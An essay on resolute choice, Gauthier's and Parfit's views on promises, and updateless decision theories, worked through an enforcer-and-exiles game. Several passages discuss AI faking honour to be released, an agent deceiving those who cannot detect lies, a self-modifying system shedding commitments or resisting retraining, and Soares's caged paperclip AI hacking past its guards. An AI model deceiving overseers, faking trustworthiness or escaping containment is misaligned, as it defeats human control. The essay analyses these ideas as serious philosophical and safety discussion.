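The philosopher Edward McClennen defended acting on past plans in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He later summarised the book as arguing that the standard theory of expected utility needs revising to allow for agents who can coordinate with their future selves and be guided by plans they have deliberately adopted. He started from a narrower problem. In *Connections*, a late chapter, he says it arises for agents who do not evaluate prospects as expected-utility theory requires, and who may therefore come to prefer abandoning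 their own plans. The enforcer maximises expected utility but faces the same kind of reversal.

An agent that cannot be resolute has to predict what it will want later and choose the best plan it will actually carry out. If the exiles judge it perfectly, such an enforcer gets 0. It could buy a device that prevents it from seizing, but a device that costs 30 would leave it with 70. A resolute enforcer plans to keep the guarantee, does so, and gets 100.

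McClennen still has to explain why the enforcer should stick to the plan once it could get 120 by dropping it. The philosopher Adrian Piper sets out McClennen's answer in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter of her *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*. A plan governs the later choice only if the agent can defend it both when making it and when carrying it out. Resolution saves scarce resources that the agent values at both times. After the exiles leave, the enforcer still prefers its 100 to the 70 or 0 it would have had if it could not be resolute. Piper agrees with McClennen that resolution takes reason rather than willpower, so a machine that has never felt temptation could be resolute too.

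The case for seizing assumes what decision theorists call separability, the principle that a rational agent should treat each later choice as if it were the start of a new problem. As Morris and Ripstein point out in introducing the debate, if separability holds, a commitment is either redundant, because the agent would do the same thing anyway, or irrational. McClennen rejects separability, and without it a commitment can make a difference.

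McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, applied the idea to political institutions. He argued that, on the standard theory, people can treat a constitutional rule only as a "maxim" for choice, and so have to settle for a second-best outcome. He thought they could do better by treating rules as real constraints. An enforcer that follows the standard theory has reason to leave the exiles' property alone only until the exiles have gone.

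### Gauthier's test for promises

David Gauthier reached a similar position from moral philosophy. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he described a "constrained maximiser", who is disposed to keep agreements with people who are disposed to do the same. As MacIntosh summarises the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire this disposition because it brings the highest utility practically attainable in dealings with such people, and once someone has acquired it, it is rational to act on it. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent": others can often, though not always, tell what they are disposed to do. In the exile game, choosing a disposition on these grounds involves the same comparison as choosing a policy, so keeping the guarantee is better if *p* is above 6/11.

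Eight years later, Gauthier revised the view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). He begins with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week after that, and both would do better by harvesting together. But the farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning his neighbour's help. He is also a poor liar, and the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. If he thinks he will have sufficient reason not to help her, he can't sincerely promise to, and he will harvest alone.

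Gauthier concludes that the farmer should sometimes keep a promise even though breaking it would be better for him from then on, but it is hard to say when. He rejects the rule that one should keep every sincere promise, because a man who foolishly promised to meet someone "come what may" should break his word if he needs the time to prepare for an important interview and his absence would hardly matter. He also rejects the rule that one should keep only promises that were rational to make. A buyer who offers $100 for something he could have had for $50 has bargained badly, but if that excused him from paying, nobody who knew it would sell to him.

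Gauthier settles on a different test, under which it is rational to honour an assurance if, when the time comes, you expect to be better off honouring it than if you had given no assurance. The buyer should pay as long as the object is worth the price to him. The enforcer should keep the guarantee, because it ends up with 100 and would have had 0 if it had never given one.

The 1994 test differs from the 1986 view when a promise turns out badly. Suppose exchanging help will be worth 8 to the farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, while harvesting alone is worth 5. The exchange has an expected value of 6.4, so promising looks worthwhile. On the 1986 view, the farmer should return the help even if he is unlucky, because the promise was a good bet, but under the 1994 test he should not, because he would have had 5 if he had never promised.

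Gauthier acknowledges a drawback to this leniency. The neighbour gets 10 if the farmer returns her help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 if they make no deal. A promise that he will keep only if he is lucky is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her, so she refuses. Gauthier's partial remedy is to let agents adopt general policies, which they judge by whether they are better off than they would have been with no such policy. For example, a firm might carry out a costly threat against a competitor that cuts prices because its policy of retaliating has left it better off overall. But it remains irrational to carry out a commitment if the agent would lose more by doing so than the whole policy could ever gain.

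The 1994 test often gives different answers from UDT and FDT in the earlier cases. It allows an enforcer that finds the hidden weapon to seize the exiles' goods, however well the exiles predict, because being destroyed is far worse than never having given a guarantee. It also releases a faction that has won power from its pact with the losers, unless the pact prevented a ruinous war and so left even the winner better off. Gauthier's position suits people who would pay the driver in the desert but not Omega.

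The test also treats threats differently from promises. Suppose the ruler threatens to burn the city, at great cost to itself, unless its opponents leave. If they stay anyway, burning the city would leave the ruler worse off than if it had made no threat, so it should not carry the threat out. An enforcer that followed Gauthier's 1986 view might still burn the city, because Gauthier then thought that a threat worth making was worth carrying out. He had used that argument to defend nuclear deterrence, but gave it up in 1994.

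### Parfit's objection

Derek Parfit objected to Gauthier's view in the 1980s and later returned to it at length. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) argues that a disposition can be in our interests and rational to acquire, yet still irrational to act on.

In Parfit's main example, two people on a desert island can read each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make the other his slave, and the other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once thought it was rational to refuse, because the disposition to ignore threats had been a good one to acquire. He later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring it had made his life go better. Parfit then changes the story so that the disposition has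 already saved the man's life once, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, but it still seems irrational for him to die over a coconut with rescuers in sight.

Gauthier could say that it is rational for people to act on a disposition only while having it benefits them. That answers the coconut case, but Parfit points out that it also undermines the case for keeping promises. Trustworthiness helps people while they negotiate an agreement, but often leaves them worse off when they have to carry it out. Likewise, a disposition to keep guarantees is worth having until the exiles leave, and after that it leaves the enforcer worse off by 20.

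Another of Parfit's examples comes from Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens a man's children, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that such acts are useful because they convince the robber that the man is mad. But suppose the robber saw him take the drug and already knows he is mad. Burning the manuscripts then achieves nothing, yet on Gauthier's view it is still rational, because it results from a disposition that was worth having.

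In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier replies to an objector who, he says, "might be" Parfit. The objector thinks that acts have a standard of success as beliefs have a standard of truth, so a useful disposition can produce an irrational act just as a useful belief can be false. Gauthier denies that acts have an independent standard. He thinks we should judge a way of deliberating by how well people's lives go when they use it, including the opportunities it opens up, and that an act is rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it.

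He illustrates this with the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar who is skilled at reading intentions will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you get the money whether or not you drink it. Many people think drinking would be irrational, and anyone who expects to think so in the morning will struggle to form the intention. Gauthier would drink. He argues that, on his opponents' view, a rational agent would have to outwit her own rationality, and he thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

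The benefits of accepting Gauthier's theory do not show that it is true. Parfit says that if a demon rewarded people for believing that an act is rational only if its agent is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie, that belief would be useful but false. He also argues that the policy can succeed without the disadvantageous act. The enforcer's disposition persuades the exiles, and keeping the guarantee afterwards is an unwelcome side effect. A follower of FDT would dispute this separation, because on that theory an accurate forecast and the later act depend on the same output of the enforcer's decision procedure. Gauthier does not use that idea, so he has less to say against Parfit's argument.

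Parfit finished his paper in 1994 and did not take *Assure and Threaten* into account. *Assure and Threaten* proposes a new test, which seems to answer only part of his objection. If the man on the island treats ignoring threats as a policy, and the policy has already saved his life, he is better off than if he had never adopted it, even if it now kills him.

It may matter little to the exiles whether the enforcer is rational, as long as it keeps the guarantee. But an enforcer that agreed with Parfit would have a reason to get rid of its disposition to keep the guarantee as soon as they had gone, and a system that can modify itself might succeed. One that agreed with Gauthier would have no such reason, because it would regard keeping the guarantee as rational.

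### Valuing the promise itself

If the enforcer cares about keeping promises, nobody has to settle that dispute. Let *h* be the utility it loses by breaking a promise. Once the exiles have left, seizing is worth 120 − *h* and keeping the guarantee is worth 100, so keeping it is the better choice when *h* is above 20, even under CDT and EDT. Schwarz favours this remedy.

The required value of *h* rises with the exiles' wealth. If a successful seizure were worth 900, *h* would have to exceed 800. But a very large *h* can deter the enforcer from giving the guarantee at all, because it might break the promise by accident. If there is a 5% chance that a rogue official will take some of the exiles' property despite the enforcer's best efforts, giving the guarantee carries an expected loss of 0.05*h*. When *h* is above 2,000, the enforcer would rather give no guarantee and fight. The enforcer must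 also regard the ruler's guarantee as its own promise, and be willing to disobey a ruler who later orders it to seize the exiles' property.

*Honorable AI*, a 2026 note by a writer who posts as Kaarel, proposes staking humanity's future on honour of this kind. People would find or create an AI of roughly human ability that keeps its promises even in extreme situations. They would offer it half the universe in return for a promise to prevent anyone from building advanced AI for 1,000 years while otherwise disturbing human life as little as possible. If it agreed, they would release it and let it make itself far more capable. Humans would then be in the exiles' position, relying on the word of something they could no longer resist.

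Kaarel's honourable agent never lies, and it can turn itself into an agent that will do what it has decided to do. When someone offers it a good deal, it can't falsely say yes, so it makes itself into an agent that will keep its side and then truthfully says yes. This is close to Gauthier's farmer, who can get help only by giving an assurance he means. Kaarel thinks honour is far more likely to arise naturally in a mind than human values or a willingness to accept correction, though his rough lower estimate of the chance for minds that evolved on other planets is only about one in ten billion. One commenter puts the figure between one in a thousand and one in ten million.

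Kaarel himself raises many of the doubts about the plan. A dishonourable AI would also make the promise, so the promise is useless unless people have already identified an honourable AI. An AI that suspected someone was looking for honour would have a reason to fake it. Training a system to write good essays about Parfit's hitchhiker would not make it honourable. The AI would have to keep its word through perhaps a million years of subjective time, while changing itself and working out what a vague promise required. Kaarel says he could not currently make such a promise to aliens, and can't name anyone he is more than 90% confident would make and keep it.

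The commenter TsviBT questions whether a highly capable agent should be honourable in this way. It might do better to be honest with those who can tell whether it is lying and to deceive those who can't. TsviBT would generally keep promises to other humans, but mainly because of human values rather than decision theory. After becoming much smarter, TsviBT would review any promises made to aliens and go back on some of them, especially if the aliens did terrible things. Kaarel replies that an agent benefits from being able to say truthfully that it will deal fairly even with people who can't predict it, because more people will then make it offers. Lying about this would also make it harder to think and plan with others. Kaarel's argument is weaker for an enforcer that no longer needs offers or partners.

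Another commenter distrusts essays about honour as evidence, because people often write to look good. But with an AI, researchers could run thousands of independent trials to check whether it does what it wrote it would do in other strange situations. The same discussion cites a 2010 experiment by the economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg, in which people who made a bare promise, much like ticking a box, were no more likely to treat a partner well. Promises made a difference when people could write freely to each other. We don't know whether AI systems resemble people in this respect, but a guarantee that exiles had negotiated with the enforcer might be more reliable than a printed form.

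### Three cases that separate the grounds

In the standard exile game, where the exiles predict well, all these approaches can lead the enforcer to keep the promise. They diverge when the exiles can't predict, when nobody made a promise, or when someone extorted one.

| Approach | Promise made, but the exiles could not predict | No promise made, though one would have been worth making | Promise extorted |
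|---|---|---|---|
| Policy selection | Seize | Keep, if the exiles could predict | Break it |
| Resolute choice | Carry out the plan it adopted, which may be to seize | Keep, if it had planned to | Keep it, unless it had planned to resist |
| Gauthier's 1994 test | Keep, unless a bluff would have worked | Seize | Keep it, if refusing would have been worse |
| Valuing promises | Keep | Seize | Depends on which promises it values |

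Suppose the exiles hear the guarantee but cannot judge the enforcer, so their forecast is no better than a coin toss. Policy selection then favours seizing. Resolution does not help them either, because an enforcer that knew this would have planned to promise and then seize, and could carry out that plan resolutely. Gauthier's test appears to protect them, since the enforcer gets 100 by keeping its promise and would have had 0 without a guarantee. But when Gauthier applies the test to threats, he counts bluffing among the agent's alternatives. If bluffing also counts for promises, the enforcer must compare 100 with the 120 it would have got from a successful bluff, and the test no longer protects the exiles.

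Honour protects these exiles because the comparison between 120 − *h* and 100 does not involve *p*. An enforcer with *h* above 20 keeps its word even to people who believed it for bad reasons, or who had to leave whatever they believed. But it can't use its honour to persuade them to leave, since they can't tell it from a lying enforcer.

Suppose the exiles left in a hurry, before anyone had promised them anything, but had studied the enforcer and correctly judged that it would leave their property alone. Under UDT and FDT, the enforcer should leave it alone if their judgement was good enough, because their departure depended on its policy, not on a promise. An enforcer that only values keeping promises has none to keep, so it seizes the property. Gauthier's test gives the same result, since when no earlier commitment restricts agents, he lets them do whatever is best from now on. Resolution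 needs a plan but not a promise, so an enforcer that had privately decided to spare the exiles could still act on that decision. If the enforcer had never considered the matter, McClennen's view would protect the exiles only if a plan it would have adopted counts as much as one it did adopt.

Extortion creates the opposite danger, that the enforcer will keep a promise it should break. Suppose a group has looted silver worth 30 from the treasury. The group was going to leave anyway, and its departure would have been worth 100 to the ruler. It threatens to burn granaries worth 40 unless the enforcer extends the guarantee to the silver, although burning them would gain the group nothing. An enforcer that honours such a promise ends up with 70. An enforcer that would later take the silver back ends up with 100, and a group that foresaw this would have no reason to make the threat. Under policy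 selection, the enforcer should therefore break the promise, but by Gauthier's test it should keep it, because refusing to make it would have left the enforcer with 60. Gauthier does allow that the rational response to people who make threats may be a policy of resisting them, and an enforcer that had already adopted such a policy could refuse.

An enforcer that values all its promises equally would let extortionists keep the silver whenever *h* was above 30. Kaarel sees the same problem in a case where kidnappers force an honourable person at gunpoint to promise them half of his future earnings. He would ask what policy one would have wanted others to know about beforehand, and reject unfair deals on that basis. So even his account of honour relies on policy selection to decide which promises are binding.

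An exception for promises made under pressure has to be narrow, because a ruler gives exiles a guarantee to avoid a fight. The enforcer could ask whether a group would have fought even with no prospect of gaining a promise by it. The group with the silver would have left quietly. The exiles in the original game would have fought, so the exception would not cover the guarantee the enforcer gave them.

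## How choosing by policy differs from precommitment

Precommitment happens at a particular time, such as when somebody locks a vault or posts a bond. A common explanation of updateless behaviour describes precommitment rather than choice by policy. According to this explanation, an enforcer that follows UDT or FDT spares the exiles because it settled its policy while they were still at home, before breaking the promise became profitable.

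An enforcer that follows UDT or FDT doesn't need to precommit. Suppose it has never thought about exiles until it learns that the ruler has guaranteed a group's property and that the group, which predicts the enforcer's conduct correctly nine times in ten, has left. It then compares policies using its prior, which leaves out the news of the departure. Keeping the guarantee is worth 90 by that prior and seizing the property is worth 12, so it keeps the guarantee, even though the exiles have already gone and seizing would now gain it an extra 20.

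Nate Soares, who wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, called it a common misconception that theories like his are about making commitments. He said this in a discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, an essay that answers one of his own. He would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker without having committed to it. When he stands at the cash machine and imagines not paying, he wrote, "I imagine dying in the desert". He might tell someone who reasons differently that he is acting as they would have committed to act, but he regards that as a pseudo-justification. The person he was debating agreed, and said he talks about commitments because other people find that explanation easier to follow.

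The exiles could predict the enforcer only because its code already existed and determined what it would do on learning that they had left. That did not make it a precommitment. A CDT enforcer's code equally determines that it will seize, and nobody would say that it had committed itself to seizing. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, argues that a good decision procedure gives the same output for the same problem wherever and whenever it runs, even if that output is sometimes to toss a coin. So others can foresee an answer that the agent has yet to work out, just as a manager can be confident that a good accountant will find the mistake in a ledger the accountant hasn't opened.

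### Agents that rewrite themselves

The commitment story does fit an agent that starts with CDT and can change its own program. Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* points out that an AI that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem will modify itself to take one if it considers in advance that it might face the problem. Similarly, if the exiles are going to inspect a CDT enforcer tomorrow, it can change their forecast by rewriting its program today, which raises its expected payoff from 12 to 90.

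The agent needn't precommit one problem at a time. It can write into its program a general commitment to do whatever it would have wanted to promise. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes this commitment and calls the result "Son of X", where X is the agent's original theory. Son of CDT will pay Omega in a counterfactual mugging, as long as Omega makes its prediction after the rewrite.

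The new program still reflects what the agent believed when writing it, and ignores only what the agent learns afterwards. In the case of the two factions that made a pact before competing for control of a state, an enforcer that rewrites itself just before the contest may honour the pact, if its rival's conduct depends on its own. If it rewrites itself the day after its side has won, it already knows who won, so it has nothing to gain from the pact and takes everything. Under UDT, with a prior that leaves the winner open, the date of the rewrite wouldn't matter.

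The new program also depends on the decision theory the agent used to write it. Suppose one group of exiles inspects the enforcer at noon, the enforcer rewrites itself at one o'clock, and a second group inspects it at two. The rewrite can cause the second group to leave, but it can't change what the first group concluded at noon. An enforcer that follows CDT therefore reasons about the first group as it did about the sealed orders, and writes a program that robs the first group and spares the second.

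An enforcer that follows EDT and hasn't yet heard what the first group decided treats its choice of program as evidence about the noon forecast, so it writes a program that spares both groups. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the causal agent's behaviour a serious defect in CDT. Under CDT, an agent should stop using CDT for future dilemmas but keep using it in any that have already begun.

### Five cases

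The table compares enforcers whose exiles have already left. It assumes the exiles' forecasts are right nine times in ten, whatever the enforcer would do. The enforcer in the second column follows CDT and can't rewrite itself, but can buy a device such as a lock or a bond.

| Case | CDT with a device | CDT after rewriting itself | EDT after rewriting itself | UDT or FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The binding came before the exiles' forecast | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
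| The forecast came first, and the enforcer could bind itself only later, before it knew whether they had left | Seize | Seize | Keep | Keep |
| Nobody foresaw the situation | Seize | Keep, if it had already rewritten itself in general terms | Keep, if it had already rewritten itself in general terms | Keep, if its prior allowed for such a case |
| The binding came in time, but the enforcer can undo it | Seize, if undoing it costs less than 20 | Keep | Keep | Keep; there is no binding to undo |
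| The enforcer first runs after the exiles have left | Seize | Seize | Seize | Keep |

All four enforcers keep the guarantee when the binding came before the forecast, so no one could tell them apart from this case alone. That may be why people so readily explain updateless behaviour as a kind of precommitment.

If the exiles have already made their forecast, the CDT enforcer has no reason to buy a lock, because the lock would cost money and couldn't cause a departure they had already decided on. An FDT enforcer might spare exiles who made their forecast before the enforcer existed, if they used its design to predict its decision procedure's output.

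Precommitment also requires someone to have thought of the danger. Schwarz discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn that we should bind ourselves to take one box even if we have no reason to expect Newcomb's problem. An enforcer could likewise bind itself to promises in general, which would cover exiles even if it had never considered them. UDT doesn't require even this general foresight, although the prior must give some weight to a situation like the one that arises.

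A binding that the enforcer can undo protects the exiles only while undoing it costs more than the enforcer would gain by seizing their property. If removing a lock costs 15, then removing it and seizing the property is worth 105, while leaving it alone is worth 100. Exiles who know this will stay abroad. Successfully rewriting the enforcer's program is more stable, because the enforcer then uses the new program to judge any proposal to change back, and exiles who had foreseen such a change would usually have stayed abroad. An FDT enforcer would reject an offer to convert it to CDT for the same reason, since converting and then seizing is another policy that the exiles could have predicted. A ruler could still retrain the enforcer against its will.

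In the last case, the exiles study the enforcer's design and leave before anyone switches it on, so its first observation is that they have gone. *Disentangling four motivations* describes such an agent as "born into" the problem. An enforcer that follows CDT or EDT could rewrite itself in its first second, but by then it knows that the exiles have left, so it has no reason to write a program that spares them. An enforcer that follows UDT or FDT keeps the guarantee even though it never had a chance to commit itself beforehand.

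The ruler may have had a chance to precommit. A ruler who follows CDT and expects the exiles to read the plans has a reason to commission an enforcer that chooses by policy. Commissioning it is a precommitment by the ruler, but the enforcer itself still has every option open and decides not to seize.

### Acting as though bound

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for acting in this way without being bound. They apply them to the transparent Newcomb problem.

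The argument from precommitment starts from the shared premise that, with enough notice, a player who follows CDT or EDT would bind herself to leave the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had. Defenders of seizing the $1,000 reject this inference because binding oneself before the forecast helps cause the million to be there, whereas leaving the $1,000 without having bound oneself causes only its loss.

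A thought experiment that Yudkowsky and Soares borrow from Yudkowsky's earlier work gives the inference some support. In it, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. Someone offers a CDT agent binding precommitments to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to refuse to smoke. She accepts the first if it takes effect before the prediction, because it makes the million more likely. She declines the second because it would not improve her health. So a CDT agent already treats a predictor differently from a lesion when she chooses what to bind herself to. FDT makes the same distinction and recommends both taking one box and smoking.

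Their objection to the evidential enforcer's blindfold rests on the value of information. An enforcer that follows UDT or FDT would pay nothing for a blindfold, because it gives the same answer whether it looks or not. But knowledge is often a disadvantage when other people respond to it. A shopkeeper may be safer if robbers believe she doesn't know the combination to the safe, and a supporter of EDT could say the blindfold is no stranger than that. If the shopkeeper were updateless and robbers could accurately predict what she would do, she would need ignorance less, since a policy of never opening the safe might keep them away.

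Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on the argument from utility, and say they would plausibly endorse self-binding or self-blinding if it brought more utility. They think everyone in the debate would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because she would get more of what she wanted from life. It would be strange if parents had reason to hide the correct theory from their children. One reply uses Parfit's demon, who rewards people for a false belief about pink bow ties. Parents in the demon's world would have a reason to hide the truth from their children, so having a reason to hide a theory doesn't show that it is false.

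Schwarz also doubts that the daughter would do better. In his case Newcomb's Revenge, the player again faces a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box, but a demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the player to take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, so people disposed to take one box in the original get $1,000 and people disposed to take both get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think the Revenge more far-fetched than the original. A reader answered that we face versions of the original whenever someone decides whether to trust us, whereas vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so such situations may not have the payoffs of Newcomb's problem.

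An agent that rates policies by its prior can take both demons into account. If they predict perfectly, taking one box in the original is the better policy as long as the Revenge is slightly less likely than the original. An enforcer might face a similar problem if a foreign ally subsidised only those rulers whose enforcers it expected to rob exiles. Suppose the ally's forecasts are right nine times in ten and the subsidy is worth *R*. A policy of keeping the guarantee is then worth 90 + 0.1*R*, and a policy of seizing is worth 12 + 0.9*R*. An enforcer that chose by policy would therefore rob the exiles if *R* were above 97.5.

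### When commitment comes free

A CDT enforcer must give something up to limit its own options if it wants the exiles to trust it. Topper finds this odd and argues that an FDT agent can avoid the sacrifice. When an accurate predictor is watching, an FDT agent treats its decision process as if it were as transparent as a public commitment. It chooses what it would have wanted to commit to, without giving up anything extra or needing an earlier chance to commit.

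Topper compares this with reputation. In ordinary game theory, what someone does today can affect only how others treat her later. But if others can partly see how she makes decisions, what she would do at the end of a deal affects how they treat her at the start.

Topper adds that the benefit is a matter of degree. In the paper's hitchhiker example, the driver judges honesty correctly only 70% of the time, so a traveller who would refuse to pay has an expected loss of $700,000, while one who would pay has an expected loss of $300,700. Paying is far better, but an honest traveller still has a 30% chance of dying. If he and the driver could sign a legally enforceable contract, he would lose only $1,000 and the cost of the contract.

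The exile game has the same gap. If the ruler could fit a lock so conspicuous that no exile would misjudge it, all the exiles would leave, and the enforcer would get 100 minus the price of the lock.

| Accuracy of the exiles' forecasts | CDT enforcer without a lock | Most it would pay for one | FDT enforcer without a lock | Most it would pay for one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.2 | 98.8 | 99 | 1 |
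| 0.9 | 12 | 88 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 48 | 52 | 60 | 40 |

Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents do not need binding precommitments. That is nearly true in this game if the exiles are excellent judges. But if they are right only six times in ten, an FDT enforcer wants a binding precommitment almost as much as a CDT enforcer does.

### Commitment theory

Schmied, whose essay sharpened the Bomb case, proposes treating the whole approach as a theory of commitment. People would make one "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Decision theory would still study which choices are rational, while commitment theory would study how we should bind our later selves to choose irrationally. A traveller at the cash machine could then admit that keeping the money was rational and pay anyway, out of loyalty to his earlier self.

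Schmied thinks this gives the same advice as FDT in practice and is easier to accept, because it requires no claims about changing the past. Schmied offers it mainly as a way around a deadlock, and believes that supporters of FDT are right about which act is correct but have not explained why.

Schwarz traces the family of theories that includes FDT to a similar idea. If we generalise Spohn's advice, we should turn ourselves into agents who always do what successful agents would do in the same situation. We might then add that these agents needn't act blindly and can choose each act because successful agents are disposed to choose it.

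The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Schmied's essay, also distinguishes the rational act, which he thinks CDT correctly identifies, from the rational algorithm, which he thinks FDT correctly identifies. He thinks Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm need not produce the rational act. He compares this to the conflict between act utilitarians, who judge each act by its results, and rule utilitarians, who judge rules. Yudkowsky objected that FDT takes the algorithm as fixed and treats the agent as determining its output, rather than comparing algorithms as though the agent could exchange one for another.

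Yudkowsky also objected that a CDT agent that makes a grand commitment becomes Son of CDT, which differs from an FDT agent and "loses all precommitment races". Suppose that on Monday a gang binds itself to burn granaries worth 40 unless it receives silver worth 30. On Tuesday a CDT enforcer makes the grand commitment. Nothing it does on Tuesday could have deterred the gang on Monday, so it hands over the silver to save the granaries. An FDT enforcer would refuse if the gang had based its decision to bind itself on a prediction of the enforcer's answer.

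Schmied answers that humans hardly face this problem, because nobody has been predicting them accurately enough to tell a person who is about to make the great commitment from one who already follows FDT. That seems right for humans, but this answer is less reassuring for an AI enforcer. Its developers may have kept copies of earlier versions, and a rival that obtained one could run it to find out how the enforcer would treat old demands.

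Another commenter noted that the great commitment covers only what a person learns after making it, because anything broader would look worse under the person's current decision theory. The commenter considered this partly an advantage. The man in Schwarz's Procreation case, for instance, would not have to have the child, because he already knew he existed when he made the commitment.

In the exile game, choosing by policy and precommitting lead to the same conduct if the enforcer made its commitment before the exiles judged it. A CDT enforcer therefore has a reason to commit soon, because its commitment would not cover any forecast the exiles had already made, while an enforcer that already follows FDT has no such deadline.

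The commitment may also be too vague to help the exiles. Schmied suggests leaving its details open, and says that if it turned out to require something crazy, people could decide they had never meant that. This should reassure someone considering the commitment, but it is a danger to the exiles, because an enforcer with the same freedom could decide after they had left that its commitment had never covered them.

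One reader would honour a past self's commitment if it cost a few hundred dollars, but said "my past self is on his own" if it meant burning to death. An enforcer with a limit like that might give up 20 to keep its promise but still seize the property of richer exiles. An enforcer that chose by policy would also seize the property of exiles who were rich enough, but its limit would depend on how well the exiles could predict it.

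If the enforcer relied on a commitment, exiles would check when the commitment was made, what it covered and who could cancel it. If the enforcer followed UDT or FDT instead, they would have to study how it reasoned, including which prior it used and whether it would treat their forecast of its decision as depending on that decision.

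## Whether the exiles' choice depended on what the enforcer would do

Exiles can predict perfectly what an enforcer will do and still gain no protection from that ability. Suppose soldiers drive a group over the border at gunpoint. The exiles know that the enforcer will take their property, but they leave because they would otherwise be shot. A policy of keeping the guarantee is then worth 100 to the enforcer and one of seizing the property is worth 120, so under UDT and FDT it should seize. The 6/11 threshold doesn't help these exiles, because it assumes that people who expect to be robbed stay at home.

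Policy selection therefore favours keeping the guarantee only if the exiles' conduct varied with the enforcer's policy. Nate Soares illustrates this condition in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022) with Omicron, "Omega's little sister". Omicron puts $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in another, and lets the player take either or both. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, she fills the boxes without considering what the player will do, so an agent that follows FDT takes both. It would also defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. Some dependence on what the player will do is necessary, but it can be weak, since taking one box in Newcomb's problem is the better choice even if the predictor is right only slightly more than half the time.

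Forecasts can look accurate even when the exiles' choice doesn't depend on what the enforcer would do. Suppose the exiles know that six in ten enforcers keep their guarantees, but can't tell which ones. They think those odds are good enough and leave. They are right about 60% of enforcers, which is above the 6/11 threshold. But they would leave whichever kind they faced, so each enforcer gains 20 by seizing. The threshold assumes that exiles judge both kinds of enforcer equally well, whereas these exiles are always right about enforcers that would keep their word and always wrong about those that would seize.

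### When only some exiles had a choice

An enforcer may not know whether a particular group could have stayed. The people of Granada could have gone on fighting in 1491, but the Crown later expelled their descendants by force. Let *w* be the prior probability that the exiles' consent mattered, meaning they would have stayed if they had expected the enforcer to rob them. Suppose the exiles accurately predict what the enforcer will do, and the enforcer has to treat all exiles alike because it can't tell whose consent mattered.

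Keeping the guarantee is worth 100 whether or not the exiles had a choice. Seizing is worth nothing if they had one, because they would have stayed, and 120 if they had none. Keeping is therefore better when 100 > 120(1 − *w*), or *w* > 1/6.

This calculation has to use the prior. If an enforcer is about to seize and sees that the exiles have left, it can infer that they had no choice, because exiles who had a choice and predicted accurately would have stayed home. An enforcer that updates on the departure would therefore seize no matter how high *w* had been.

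Suppose the exiles who have a choice judge the enforcer correctly with probability *p*. Keeping is then worth 100*pw* + 100(1 − *w*), and seizing is worth 120(1 − *p*)*w* + 120(1 − *w*). Keeping is better when *w* > 1/(11*p* − 5), so *w* has to be higher than if these exiles never misjudged the enforcer.

| Accuracy of exiles who have a choice | Least probability that they had one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
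| 0.9 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 31% |
| 0.6 | 63% |
| 6/11 | 100% |

The exiles' wealth matters as it did before. If a successful seizure were worth 900, even perfect predictors would need *w* to be above 8/9.

An enforcer that can distinguish the two groups does better by sparing those who had a choice and robbing those who had none. If the groups are equally common, this policy is worth 110 on average, compared with 100 for sparing everybody and 60 for robbing everybody. Imperfect evidence can be enough. Suppose the archives contain an expulsion order for nine in ten of the groups that had no choice and, through clerical errors, for one in ten of those that had a choice. Then only a tenth of the groups with an order on file had a choice. That is below 1/6, so the enforcer robs every group with an order and spares the rest. Groups that have a choice but a mistaken order on file will foresee this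 and stay to fight.

Policy selection thus gives the least protection to the people whom the ruler has treated worst. It can also give a ruler a reason to leave people no choice, because expelling and robbing them is worth more to the ruler than a peaceful bargain if the expulsion costs less than 20. People who are driven out have to rely on the enforcer valuing promise-keeping for its own sake.

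Exiles who have a choice could protect those who have none. Soares imagines a world in which a tenth of an agent's opponents are rocks that always cooperate, and the rest cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. An agent that follows FDT would cooperate with the rocks. Exiles who have a choice might likewise refuse to leave unless they expected the enforcer to spare those who had none, either out of solidarity or because they feared that a clerical error would put them in the wrong group. If the enforcer would rob the people without a choice, it would then lose the peaceful departure of everyone who had one, so the threshold would again be 1/6, even if the enforcer could tell the groups apart. Soares doubts that many agents would hold out for the sake of the rocks.

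### Releasing an AI on a guess

Soares wrote the essay to argue against the hope that a superintelligent AI would leave humanity a few stars or galaxies because it followed a theory like FDT. The AI in his example wants only paperclips. He expects that a real one would manipulate or hack its way past its guards, but for the sake of argument he supposes that people can keep it locked up and offer to release it in return for half the universe.

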